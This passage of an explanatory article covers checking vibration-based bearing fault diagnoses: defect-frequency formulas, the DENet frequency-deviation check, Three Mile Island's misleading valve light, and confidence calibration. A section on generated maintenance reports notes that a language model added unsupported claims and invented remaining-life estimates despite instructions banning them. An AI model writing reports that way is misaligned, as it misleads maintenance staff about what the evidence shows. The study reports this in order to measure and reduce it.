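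A 0 in the table is less reliable than a 1. If mild cavitation lowers the pressure rise by 1 per cent and the normal scatter is 3 per cent, the residual stays under its threshold and the pump shows 1, 1, 0, the same pattern as a bad bearing. A missing symptom should rule out a fault only if the fault would have been severe enough to produce a detectable symptom.

### The bearing-frequency test

Suppose the outer ring is fixed and the balls roll without sliding. The balls then pass a pit in the outer race at a rate of

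f_outer = (n/2) f (1 − (d/D) cos φ)

where n is the number of balls, f the number of shaft revolutions per second, d the diameter of a ball, D the diameter of the circle through the centres of the balls, and φ the contact angle at which the balls press on the races. The cage that carries the balls turns at (f/2)(1 − (d/D) cos φ), a little under half the shaft speed, and all n balls pass the pit in each turn of the cage. A pit in the inner race turns with the shaft and meets the balls more often, so its formula has a plus sign in place of the minus.

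The drive-end bearing in the Case Western test rig has nine balls, a d/D of 0.2034 and a contact angle of zero. At 1,796 revolutions per minute the shaft makes 29.93 revolutions per second, so

f_outer = 4.5 × 29.93 × (1 − 0.2034) = 107.3 Hz

f_inner = 4.5 × 29.93 × (1 + 0.2034) = 162.1 Hz

Each strike makes the housing ring briefly at a much higher frequency than that of the strikes themselves. Analysts usually trace the outline of this ringing, called the envelope, and measure how often it repeats, rather than looking for the strike frequency in the raw signal. Suppose the envelope spectrum has a clear peak at 108.4 Hz. This supports an outer-race defect, because the peak is 1 per cent above the outer-race prediction and 54 Hz below the inner-race one. It is also 3.62 times the shaft speed, which doesn't fit the once or twice per revolution expected from misalignment.

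An error in the shaft speed could easily explain the remaining 1.1 Hz. Both predicted frequencies are proportional to that speed, and a true speed of 1,814 revolutions per minute would account for the whole difference. Using the nameplate speed is risky because motors slow under load. If the technician assumed 1,796 revolutions per minute while the shaft was turning at 1,730, a pit in the outer race would produce a peak at 103.4 Hz, almost 4 Hz below the predicted frequency, even though the diagnosis was correct.

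Slip has a similar effect, because real balls slide a little as well as roll. This typically moves the peak by about one per cent and broadens it. A cage that turns more slowly than its ideal speed lowers the outer-race frequency, so it wouldn't explain a peak above the predicted frequency.

Short recordings make the comparison less precise, because a recording of T seconds can only separate frequencies that are at least about 1/T Hz apart. A ten-second recording has a resolution of 0.1 Hz, which is ample. A one-second recording can barely separate 107.3 Hz from 108.4 Hz. A 16-millisecond recording has a resolution of 62.5 Hz, which is wider than the gap between the inner and outer frequencies.

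An analyst needs a tolerance to allow for all these errors, but a wider one makes a chance match more likely. A tolerance of 2 per cent either way gives a window 4.3 Hz wide. If a spectrum from 0 to 500 Hz contains 20 unrelated peaks at random positions, the chance that at least one falls in the window is 16 per cent. Setting the tolerance before looking at the spectrum helps, as does checking for further peaks at two and three times the predicted frequency, because repeated strikes normally produce them. A missing peak is weaker evidence, since the pit may still be too small, or the sensor too far away, for a peak to show.

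### A network that predicts the frequency

*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (July 2026) proposes building this check into the diagnosis. Its Diagnostic Evidence Network, or DENet, takes a short segment of a vibration signal and returns a fault label, a predicted characteristic frequency and a map of where sudden bursts occur in the signal. Software then compares the predicted frequency with the theoretical frequency for the reported fault. If DENet reports an outer-race defect but predicts a frequency 30 Hz away from the outer-race value, the diagnosis is worth rechecking. The comparison requires the bearing's geometry and the shaft speed but not the true diagnosis, so a plant could use it on live data.

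During training, the target for each faulty sample was the theoretical frequency of its fault, and the target for each healthy sample was the shaft frequency. If every outer-race sample has the same target, the network can recognise the fault and output a memorised number without estimating the frequency from the signal. To discourage this, the researchers randomly chose about half of the training segments, sped them up or slowed them down by up to a quarter, and changed the target frequency to match.

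The check was tested on bearings from Paderborn University at one shaft speed and on bearings from Jiangnan University at three. The usual alternative is softmax confidence, the score a network gives its chosen label. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| | Paderborn | Jiangnan |
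|---|---|---|
| Average error of the predicted frequency | 6.17 Hz | 6.10 Hz |
| AUROC of the frequency deviation | 0.970 | 0.871 |
| AUROC of softmax confidence | 0.983 | 0.969 |
| AUROC of both combined | 0.984 | 0.971 |
| Errors at over 99% confidence, deviation up to 10 Hz | 7 of 15,960 | 1 of 1,382 |
| Errors at over 99% confidence, deviation above 10 Hz | 7 of 905 | 2 of 278 |

The frequency check is worse overall than the network's own confidence at identifying wrong diagnoses, and adding it to the confidence score improves the AUROC by only 0.001 or 0.002. It is more useful when the network is very confident. On the Paderborn data, confident diagnoses with a large deviation were wrong about 18 times as often as those with a small one. A plant that accepted every diagnosis above 99 per cent confidence would have missed all 14 errors in that group. The frequency check would have flagged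 seven of them, but someone would have had to review 905 diagnoses, or about 129 for each error found. That may be worthwhile before an expensive shutdown but not for a routine inspection. The Jiangnan result is similar, but with only three errors in total it could easily be due to chance.

Adding the extra outputs to four different network designs changed accuracy by no more than 0.17 percentage points in either direction.

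All these figures probably overstate the system's performance. The Paderborn test set contains exactly a fifth of the inner-race segments (7,981 of 39,905), but only four bearings had that kind of damage. A split by whole bearings could not produce a fifth, so the same bearings must appear in both training and test sets. Neighbouring segments also share half their data points. Vieira and colleagues found that this kind of leakage inflates scores. Nobody has shown how well the frequency check works on a bearing that the network has never seen, and all the damage was artificial.

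### How independent the check is

The theoretical frequency in DENet's comparison is calculated from geometry and shaft speed, so errors in the network cannot affect it. But the predicted frequency comes from the same network and internal features as the diagnosis it is supposed to test.

DENet may not be measuring a frequency. The Paderborn segments last 16 milliseconds, long enough for only 1.2 strikes from an outer-race pit, so the signal barely repeats. The researchers presume that the network relies on other features linked to the fault type and speed, such as how quickly the ringing dies away. They left the Case Western bearings out of this part of the study because, at a single speed, predicting the frequency is close to looking up a constant for each fault. The same problem affects the Paderborn data, which also come from a single speed. The Jiangnan data are a better test, and on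 them the network's average error was 6.10 Hz, compared with 9.37 Hz for the best lookup table. The network therefore does extract some information about speed, but the check was worse at detecting errors on this dataset.

The shared features matter most when the network misses a fault. In one Paderborn run, DENet called 182 damaged bearing samples healthy, which accounted for 44 per cent of all its errors in that run. Missed faults are usually the most expensive errors. The check doesn't cover healthy verdicts, and the researchers doubt that extending it would help, because on many of these samples the predicted frequency had also moved to the value for a healthy bearing, so the two wrong outputs agreed. They conclude that catching such errors needs evidence from outside the shared network.

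Some physical evidence was available to check the diagnosis. Each Paderborn recording lasts four seconds, so an ordinary envelope spectrum of the whole recording would have a resolution of 0.25 Hz. The spectrum would rely on the same sensor as the diagnosis but not on any part of the trained network.

A check catches more errors when it fails independently of the diagnosis. Suppose 10 per cent of diagnoses are wrong and an independent check passes one in ten of those. Only 1 per cent of all diagnoses will then be wrong and still pass. If the check instead fails whenever the diagnosis is wrong, the figure stays at 10 per cent, and the responder is worse off for believing the diagnosis was checked.

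### The valve light at Three Mile Island

In the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, operators mistook a dependent reading for an independent one. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that mechanical malfunctions started the accident and human errors made it much worse. A relief valve opened, as it should, when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, but it stuck open when the pressure fell again, and coolant began to escape.

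The President's Commission found that the valve's light in the control room showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was shut. They did not heed other indications, and the leak continued for more than two hours.

The light was working correctly, but it would have looked the same whether the valve had closed or jammed. If the valve had closed, the drain pipe downstream would have cooled and the leak would have stopped. According to BTW Media, an online news outlet, the instruments instead showed drain piping hotter than normal, rising radiation in the containment building, a filling sump and falling coolant pressure. Each of these readings depended on where the coolant was going, not on the command to the valve.

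The operators also misread the water level in the pressuriser, the tank below the valve. They feared that the system was filling up completely, so they cut the emergency cooling flow from 1,000 gallons per minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the flow alone. A high water level could mean either too much water or a leak at the top of the tank. The operators could have told the two apart by the falling pressure, since an overfilled system should not lose pressure. The level had also risen while the pressure fell at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977, when the same kind of relief valve stuck open, but nobody had passed the lesson on to other operators.

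Independent evidence helps only if the responder can find it and knows what it means. The operators overlooked the better evidence partly because of the control room's design and the emergency procedure. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The procedure did not make clear that a stuck-open relief valve would keep leaking coolant until somebody closed the backup valve.

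The same questions apply to any check on the pump: would the reading be different if the diagnosis were wrong, and could a single failure make both the diagnosis and the check wrong?

| Check on "outer-race defect" | What it shares with the diagnosis | What could mislead both |
|---|---|---|
| Another AI model on the same recording | Sensor, cable and recording, and perhaps training data | A faulty sensor, interference, the same gap in training |
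| An envelope spectrum of the same recording | Sensor, cable and recording | A faulty sensor, interference at the strike rate |
| A portable meter on the housing | Only the vibration of the housing | Vibration from a neighbouring machine |
| A search for metal particles in the grease | Nothing in the measuring chain | Very little, though the particles may come from another part |

Checking with the portable meter takes a minute and removes the biggest shared weakness. The grease sample is the most independent of the four checks, but it can't be used to distinguish an outer-race pit from other wear inside the bearing. A technician who used both checks would have much better grounds for ordering a bearing than one who asked three AI models about the same recording.

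### Saliency maps and fluent explanations

People can easily mistake the explanations that come with many diagnostic systems for evidence about the machine. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of the input that most affected the network's answer. Researchers have adapted several ways of producing these maps to vibration signals, and they are useful for finding out whether a network relies on an irrelevant feature, such as a burst of noise at the start of every recording. But a saliency map describes only the network, so if the network wrongly reports an outer-race defect, the map will still highlight whatever led to the mistake.

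The DENet study notes that there is no theoretical value to compare a saliency map with, so an expert has to judge by eye whether it looks plausible. A highlighted band becomes physical evidence only when someone compares it with a number obtained independently of the network, such as 107.3 Hz. DENet's own map of sudden bursts has the same limitation. Healthy bearings also produce bursts, and the study presents the map only as a guide to which parts of the signal to inspect.

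Written explanations can be even more persuasive. DENet passes its outputs to a language model, which writes a maintenance report but does not affect the diagnosis. The researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on example reports written by Claude Opus 4.6. They compared it with the same model without fine-tuning, given only instructions, on 200 records held back from training. They counted a claim as unsupported if it went beyond the record.

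| | Detailed instructions | Instructions and one example | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with an unsupported claim | 12% | 10% | 2% |
| Reports with an invented quantity | 6% | 4% | 0% |

All three versions copied the numbers in the record correctly. But the model also added claims that the record didn't support, including made-up estimates of the bearing's remaining life, even though the instructions explicitly banned such additions. In one report it attributed the bursts to a "defect-induced impact source", when the record showed only that bursts had occurred. Fine-tuning reduced the number of reports with such additions to four in 200, at least for this small model from 2024. A larger model might follow the instructions better without fine-tuning.

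In this test, a claim counts as supported if it matches DENet's record, which can be wrong. If DENet mistakes an inner-race fault for an outer-race one, a report that is completely faithful to the record will clearly explain the wrong diagnosis. Reports also lost points for requesting further verification when confidence and frequency match were both very high, and the fine-tuned model learned to recommend repairs in such cases. Both scores come from the same network, so one does not independently confirm the other.

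Physical evidence can help language models as well as technicians. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* found that models were less easily misled by wrong advice on the Case Western bearings when they had physical evidence suited to the task. For a technician, the useful part of a DENet report is the pair of frequencies. One report on an outer-race fault gives a predicted frequency of 74.63 Hz and a theoretical frequency of 76.32 Hz. The technician can confirm the theoretical frequency with a calculator and the bearing's data sheet, but needs a longer recording, preferably from a different sensor, to check the predicted one.

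## What a confidence score means and how to test it

Suppose a diagnostic system reports "outer-race bearing defect, 85 per cent" for a pump. A technician can check the diagnosis by looking for a pit in the bearing's outer race, but that one inspection can't show whether the confidence score should have been 85 or 60 per cent. Testing the score requires many diagnoses. If the system rates a few hundred diagnoses at 85 per cent, about 85 in every 100 of them should be correct.

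Agreement of this kind is called calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

where Ŷ is the fault the system names, Y is the actual fault and P̂ is the system's confidence. In words, a share p of the diagnoses with confidence p is correct. A system is overconfident if the share is lower than the confidence, and underconfident if it is higher. Underconfidence does harm too, because maintenance staff may take a correct diagnosis too lightly, as *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* points out.

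Calibration is different from accuracy, which is the share of all diagnoses that are correct. A system that is right 99 times in 100 but always displays 70 per cent confidence is very accurate but badly calibrated.

Calibration also differs from discrimination, which is how well the scores separate correct diagnoses from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, which the DENet researchers used to compare their frequency check with softmax confidence. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and a system that gives every diagnosis the same score gets 0.5, the same as guessing. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, but scores that had been well calibrated would now be too low. DENet's high AUROC on the Paderborn bearings therefore can't show whether diagnoses with a score of 99 per cent are correct 99 per cent of the time.

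A diagnosis's confidence score is separate from the severity of the fault. A system may assign 95 per cent confidence to a tiny pit that will not matter for months, and 20 per cent to a cracked shaft that could fail today. The score is also separate from the operator's trust in the system. An operator who has seen ten good diagnoses in a row may feel sure of the eleventh whatever the screen shows. How people interpret the displayed percentages is a different question from whether the percentages are right.

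### A table of 1,000 diagnoses

Suppose a plant has logged 1,000 diagnoses and established the actual fault in every case. The system used only three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points |
| 75% | 300 | 195 | 65% | 10 points |
| 55% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 0 points |

The most common summary of such a table is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of diagnoses at each level:

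ECE = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.06

On average, then, the stated confidence is 6 percentage points away from the share correct. Most real systems produce scores with many decimal places, so researchers sort the diagnoses into bins of similar confidence and compare the mean confidence in each bin with the share correct. *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (2026), for example, uses ten equal bins and reports the ECE beside the accuracy for gearbox and motor faults. A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the confidence, and a perfectly calibrated system would give a diagonal line.

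An ECE is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases were used to calculate it. Even a perfectly calibrated system will miss the diagonal by chance, and because the formula ignores the direction of each gap, these chance errors add up instead of cancelling. With 1,000 diagnoses in the proportions above, a perfectly calibrated system would have an average ECE of about 0.014, so an ECE of 0.06 indicates a real fault in the scores. With 50 diagnoses, the average would be about 0.065, so a vendor who measured 0.06 would learn almost nothing about whether the system is well calibrated.

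The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. In *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues (2025) built a fault detector for the electric valves of a rocket engine and tested it on simulated data. They adjusted its scores by isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function from scores to observed frequencies. The adjusted detector had an ECE of 0.008 with five bins and 0.033 with ten. With five bins, the adjustment cut the ECE from 0.041 to 0.008 but raised the maximum calibration error, the gap in the worst bin, from 0.30 to 0.57. The average gap can shrink while the largest gap grows if the worst bin holds few cases. In the plant's table, the maximum calibration error is 0.10.

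### A calibrated system that is no help

The system was right in 790 of the 1,000 cases, or 79 per cent. A second system that gave the same diagnoses but displayed 79 per cent confidence for every one would be perfectly calibrated on these cases, with an ECE of zero.

The constant score is useless for deciding which diagnoses to check. A technician with time for 100 checks could use the original system's scores to pick the 100 diagnoses rated at 55 per cent, and would find 45 errors. With the constant score, the technician would have to pick at random and would find about 21.

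The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. For right-or-wrong outcomes it is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one:

B = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

Lower is better. A wrong diagnosis at 95 per cent confidence adds 0.95² = 0.90 to the sum, while one at 55 per cent adds only 0.30. The table below compares the original scores with the constant 79 per cent and with scores corrected to match the observed 90, 65 and 55 per cent.

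| Scores | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 95, 75, 55% | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.152 |
| Corrected: 90, 65, 55% | 0 | 0.71 | 0.147 |
| Constant: 79% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.166 |

The original scores are miscalibrated, but they still get a better Brier score than the constant because they help identify which diagnoses are likely to be wrong. Correcting them improves the Brier score a little more without changing the AUROC.

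Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, describes 82 measures of calibration and explains how the Brier score splits into three parts:

B = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

For the original scores this is 0.0045 − 0.0189 + 0.1659. Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration. Resolution measures how well the scores sort cases into groups with different success rates, and it is zero for the constant score. Uncertainty, by far the largest term, depends only on the overall share correct and here equals 0.79 × 0.21. Brier scores are therefore a poor way to compare confidence scores from two plants, since the plant with easier faults will usually get a better Brier score even if its confidence scores are worse.

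### Common faults and rare ones

The overall accuracy of the 600 diagnoses scored at 95 per cent can hide much lower accuracy for some faults. Suppose the system named a common fault in 580 of them and was right 535 times, and named a rare fault in the other 20 and was right 5 times. It would then be right 92 per cent of the time when it named the common fault and 25 per cent of the time when it named the rare one, despite showing the same 95 per cent confidence for both.

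The split leaves the ECE at exactly 0.06, because the system is overconfident in both groups and the errors still add up to the same total. The maximum calibration error rises from 0.10 to 0.70, but a plant that tracked only the ECE would miss this increase.

This pattern can easily arise when a common fault occasionally gives readings that look like those of a rare one, because the lookalikes can outnumber the genuine cases.

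Lane distinguishes three standards. Top-label calibration, the most common, covers only the fault that the system ranks first. Class-wise calibration covers each fault separately, so cavitation should be the fault in a fifth of the cases where the system gives it a 20 per cent chance, whether or not it ranked first. Full calibration requires the whole set of probabilities to be right together. The stricter standards matter when an unlikely fault would be the most damaging. If the pump's display gives 85 per cent to the bearing and 12 per cent to cavitation, the operator may want to act on the 12 per cent, and a good record on top-ranked faults doesn't show whether that figure is reliable.

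Basora and colleagues drew a separate reliability diagram for each of three types of valve fault. The scores for two types were already excellent. Only the scores for the third type, whose data overlapped heavily with the data for the other two, had room for improvement.

A simulator can supply examples of every fault, but a plant has to wait for rare faults to happen. If 5 out of 20 diagnoses of rare faults are correct, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 9 to 49 per cent. This rules out a displayed confidence score of 95 per cent, but it can't show whether the score should be 10 or 45. Estimating the share to within 5 points either way would take nearly 300 such diagnoses. At 20 per thousand, the plant would need more than 14,000 diagnoses in total, all with a confirmed cause.

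Planting rare faults produces more cases, but they show only how often the system recognises a rare fault that is present. The responder needs to know how often a reported rare fault is real, which depends on how many lookalikes normal operation produces.

### Why neural networks are often overconfident

A neural classifier ends with one raw score for each fault on its list. The softmax function turns these scores into percentages by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

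pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax outputs are positive and add up to 1, so they look like probabilities, but the formula doesn't ensure that they match how often the network is right. Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) warn in *面向可信机械故障诊断的模型校准方法* ("a model calibration method for trustworthy mechanical fault diagnosis") that softmax output can be significantly biased when used directly as a confidence level.

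Training tends to push confidence scores up. The usual training loss for one example is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true fault. The loss is 0.105 when p is 90 per cent, 0.010 at 99 per cent and 0.001 at 99.9 per cent. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising p on those examples. The network makes more mistakes on new examples, but its confidence stays high.

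Guo and colleagues studied a 110-layer network trained to sort photographs into 100 categories. Late in training, its error rate on new images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while its probabilities for those images got worse. Deeper and wider networks were more overconfident, although Guo and colleagues say they can't claim that size was the cause.

Their finding is from 2017, and neural networks are not always overconfident. Lane cites later work in which a network's design affected calibration more than its size did, and some recent designs were among the best calibrated. A buyer should ask for a calibration measurement on the actual system instead of assuming that its confidence scores are too high or too low.

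### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number T before applying softmax. For example, a network might give a bearing fault a raw score of 4, cavitation 1 and misalignment 0.

| | Bearing | Cavitation | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability at T = 1 | 94% | 5% | 2% |
| Probability at T = 2 | 74% | 16% | 10% |

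The bearing still ranks first and misalignment last, so the diagnosis and the system's accuracy stay the same. A higher T moves the probabilities towards an even split of 33 per cent each, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest average loss on cases the network did not train on, and finding it takes a fraction of a second.

In tests by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Most of their evidence comes from photographs, but *Calibrated Adaptive Teacher for Domain Adaptive Intelligent Fault Diagnosis* (2023) compared four corrections on the Paderborn bearing recordings under varying operating conditions, and temperature scaling was the most effective and needed the least computation.

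Temperature scaling does little to show which diagnoses deserve a check. With only two possible answers, a single temperature can't change the order of cases by confidence. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which tested computer outlines of regions in images, found that temperature scaling had no effect or a slightly harmful one on the choice of pixels to refer for review. With three or more answers, the order can change. If one alarm has raw scores of 3, 0 and 0 and another has 2, 0 and −10, the system is 91 per cent confident about the first and 88 per cent about the second. At a temperature of 2, the figures are 69 and 73 per cent.

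Temperature scaling needs less data than most corrections because it fits only one number, the temperature T. In an image test in *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026), the ECE after scaling was 0.011 when T was fitted on 5,000 cases and 0.024 when it was fitted on 250. Many plants confirm fewer than 250 diagnoses a year. More flexible corrections can do much worse. When Guo and colleagues fitted a full matrix of about 10,000 numbers to the photograph network, its ECE rose from 16.5 to 25.5 per cent. Fitting a separate temperature for each fault might help with miscalibrated rare faults, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that it takes more data and may overfit, and rare faults have the least data.

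The cases used to choose T also have to resemble those the system will diagnose. If an engineer fits T on segments of recordings from the training bearings, the network will be right almost every time and will seem to need little correction. Wrong labels can also distort the choice of T. In *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, a thesis mainly about medical images, Penso (2025) found that calibration is more sensitive to wrong labels than training is. Maintenance logs contain many wrong labels, because a symptom can stop for a reason other than the one the technician writes down.

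Sometimes a classifier's scores are best left uncorrected. In the study by Basora and colleagues, the classifier that told the three valve faults apart had an ECE of only 0.006 before correction, and fitting an S-shaped curve to its scores raised that to 0.068.

### A temperature for each recording

Suppose half of a plant's recordings are clean and half are noisy, and the system displays 90 per cent confidence for all of them. It is right 98 per cent of the time on the clean ones and 82 per cent on the noisy ones. Its average accuracy is 90 per cent, so a single temperature has no overall error to correct, but the display understates accuracy on clean recordings and overstates it on noisy ones. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) object in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* that a fixed temperature typically lowers the confidence of individual predictions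 whether or not they are correct. *Calibration Attention* (2025) makes the related point that using one temperature assumes the same miscalibration for every input.

The alternative is to let T depend on the recording. *A confidence calibration method for reliable fault diagnosis* (*Journal of Vibration and Control*, February 2026) applies input-dependent temperatures to fault diagnosis, particularly under strong noise. In the example above, a higher T for noisy recordings and a lower T for clean ones could make the displayed confidence match the accuracy in both cases.

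*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) gives one way to choose the temperature T for classifiers in general. The method ranks a new case by its confidence and sets T as a straight-line function of that rank, which requires fitting two numbers instead of one. If T ran from 1 for the most confident case to 2 for the least confident, a case in the middle of the ranking with raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 would get T = 1.5 and a confidence of 83 per cent.

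A method like this should have to beat a single temperature on clean and noisy recordings separately, using bearings not used to train the model or fit T. A lower ECE over the whole collection would not be enough, because the overall ECE in the example was already zero.

Other researchers change the training instead. Shao and colleagues penalise overconfidence by an amount that varies between training samples. *Uncertainty-Aware Fault Diagnosis Under Calibration* (Lin and Li, 2024) adds a miscalibration term to the training loss of a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a range of values for its weights, and tests the method on two bearing datasets. Both approaches require access to training, which a plant that has bought a finished system rarely has. Such a plant can still fit a temperature if the vendor exposes the raw scores.

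### When most alarms are false

A very good detector can produce mostly false alarms if the fault is rare. Suppose 1 reading in 1,000 comes from a pump with the fault. The detector catches 99 per cent of the faulty readings and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the healthy ones. Out of 100,000 readings, this gives

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 99 | 1 |
| No fault | 999 | 98,901 |

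Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9 per cent, are real. The share of readings with the fault is called the base rate, and it affects this percentage as much as the detector's quality does. If a laboratory tested the same detector on equal numbers of faulty and healthy readings, 99 per cent of its alarms would be real. A vendor could truthfully quote that figure, but a plant that took it as the chance that one of its own alarms is real would overestimate that chance by a factor of eleven.

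If another test with the same error rates also indicates the fault, and its errors are independent of the detector's, the probability that the fault is real rises from 9 to 91 per cent.

The base rate also affects systems that display a percentage. Basora and colleagues developed their valve detector on data in which 75 per cent of the cases were faulty. In a later test set only 14 per cent were, and the detector's ECE rose from about 0.04 to 0.44. When they removed one type of simulated valve run from the test set, the share of faults returned to its original level and the problem disappeared.

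Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. At a base rate of 75 per cent, the odds of a fault are 3 to 1 before the reading. If a calibrated detector then displays 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1, the reading has multiplied the odds by 3. At a base rate of 14 per cent, the starting odds are 0.14 to 0.86, and the same reading raises them to 0.42 to 0.86, a probability of 33 per cent. An engineer can correct every score this way, provided that faulty and healthy readings each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed. Basora and colleagues point out that the new base rate is difficult to estimate in practice. Changes in the machines or the readings can also make the scores miscalibrated, and this formula doesn't correct for them.

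Developers often rebalance their training data so that the scarcer class counts for more, which can introduce the same error. When Basora and colleagues did this with weights, the detector's ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.14. Moving the alarm threshold instead left the probabilities unchanged. Raising it from 0.75 to 0.92 cut the false alarms in their two test sets from 21 to 1, but increased the share of missed faults from about 30 to 40 per cent.

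### What a displayed percentage should state

The pump's "85 per cent" could be the probability that something is wrong with the bearing, that the outer race has a defect, or that replacing the bearing will stop the vibration. These events have different probabilities, so a score calibrated against one may be wrong for the others. The display should show which event the score refers to, and the log that supports the score should count a prediction as correct when that same event occurs.

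A confidence score should also come with a list of the alternative faults it covers. Softmax percentages add up to 100 across the listed faults, so a classifier with no label for a broken sensor assigns no probability to one. Suppose the classifier gives a fault 85 per cent, but broken sensors cause 10 per cent of similar alarms and produce readings that it can't distinguish from those of listed faults. The 85 per cent should then fall to 0.85 × 0.9, or about 77 per cent.

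The cases behind the number matter just as much, including how many there were, which machines they came from, how common each fault was and how many of the diagnoses were confirmed. This also applies when a language model writes "85 per cent" in its answer. For the pump, an adequate display might read: "Outer-race defect in the motor-end bearing, 85 per cent. Alternatives considered: cavitation, misaligned shafts, faulty sensor. On pumps of this type, the system made 240 outer-race diagnoses at 80 to 90 per cent last year. Technicians opened 200 of the bearings and confirmed 168." An operator has no time to read all that during an alarm, but the maintenance planner can read it beforehand and decide whether the operator should see the number at all.

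## Confidence on unfamiliar machines and new faults

The record behind the pump's "85 per cent" comes from pumps that ran last year, at that year's speeds and with that year's faults. Researchers call any difference between the data a system was built on and the data it is used on distribution shift. Four kinds matter for a pump, and they affect the score differently.

| Change | At the pump | Effect on the score |
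|---|---|---|
| New load or speed | The plant slows the pump from 1,500 to 900 revolutions per minute | Accuracy falls, and confidence often stays high |
| Different machine of the same type | The plant buys a second pump and bolts it to a lighter frame | The same, and no confirmed diagnoses exist for the new pump |
| Changed frequency of faults | A new inlet strainer keeps clogging, so cavitation becomes three times as common | The score is wrong by an amount an engineer can calculate |
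| Fault absent from training | The bolts that hold the pump to its base work loose | The true cause isn't on the list, so every listed cause gets too much |

A change in how often each fault occurs is the easiest to correct for, because the Bayes' rule correction for a new base rate also works with several faults. Suppose a classifier gives a bearing fault 85 per cent, cavitation 12 and misalignment 3. If cavitation is now three times as common relative to the other two, its 12 becomes 36. Dividing by the new total of 124 gives 69 per cent for the bearing fault and 29 for cavitation.

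Running a machine at a new speed changes its vibration readings. The balls in the Case Western bearing strike a pit in the outer race about 90 times per second at 1,500 revolutions per minute and 54 times per second at 900, so a classifier that has learned where the peaks fall at 1,500 will find none there at 900.

A network trained on one machine can do little or no better than guessing on another. In *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests*, Mei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five networks on the Case Western bearings and tested them on bearings from a rig at Southeast University, then did the reverse. The networks were right 24 to 36 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four possible labels. The two rigs differ in more ways than two pumps of the same model would, so this is close to a worst case.

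### A loose bolt with no label

Mechanical looseness makes a machine vibrate once per revolution and at multiples of that rate, much as shaft misalignment does. Suppose a classifier can choose only among bearing defects, cavitation and misalignment, and it gives a pump with loose bolts raw scores of 0, 1 and 5 for those faults. Softmax converts these scores into a 98 per cent probability of misalignment.

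Raw scores of −6, −5 and −1 would also give 98 per cent, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. A recording that fits misalignment well and a recording that fits all three labels badly can therefore produce the same confidence figure. Raising the temperature to 2 would reduce the figure to 82 per cent, but it would also lower the confidence of correct diagnoses.

*A novel multi-source sensor correlation adaptive fusion framework with uncertainty quantification* (Yu, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale. A model trained on gearbox conditions and then given data from a motor or a bearing often has to assign it to a gearbox category, and does so with high confidence.

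### Twelve transfers on the Paderborn rig

*Calibrated Adaptive Teacher for Domain Adaptive Intelligent Fault Diagnosis* (Forest and Fink, 2023) is an early attempt to correct a network's confidence when conditions change. Forest and Fink used recordings from the Paderborn rig under four operating conditions. They trained a network on labelled recordings from one condition and tested it on another, for twelve transfers in all. Without any correction, the results depended heavily on what had changed between the two conditions.

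| Change from the standard condition | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Load torque cut from 0.7 to 0.1 newton metres | 78% | 17% |
| Radial force cut from 1,000 to 400 newtons | 30% | 62% |
| Speed cut from 1,500 to 900 revolutions per minute | 15% | 79% |

If the network was overconfident at every level, its confidence in the last row averaged about 94 per cent, while 15 per cent of those diagnoses were right.

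The repair has four steps.

1. The network learns from labelled recordings made under the old condition.
2. It also learns to describe recordings in a way that hides which condition they came from. A second network tries to tell the conditions apart, and training rewards the first for defeating it.
3. A "teacher" copy of the network labels unlabelled recordings from the new condition, and a "student" copy trains on the labels in which the teacher is most confident.
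4. Temperature scaling corrects the teacher's confidence before the student receives those labels.

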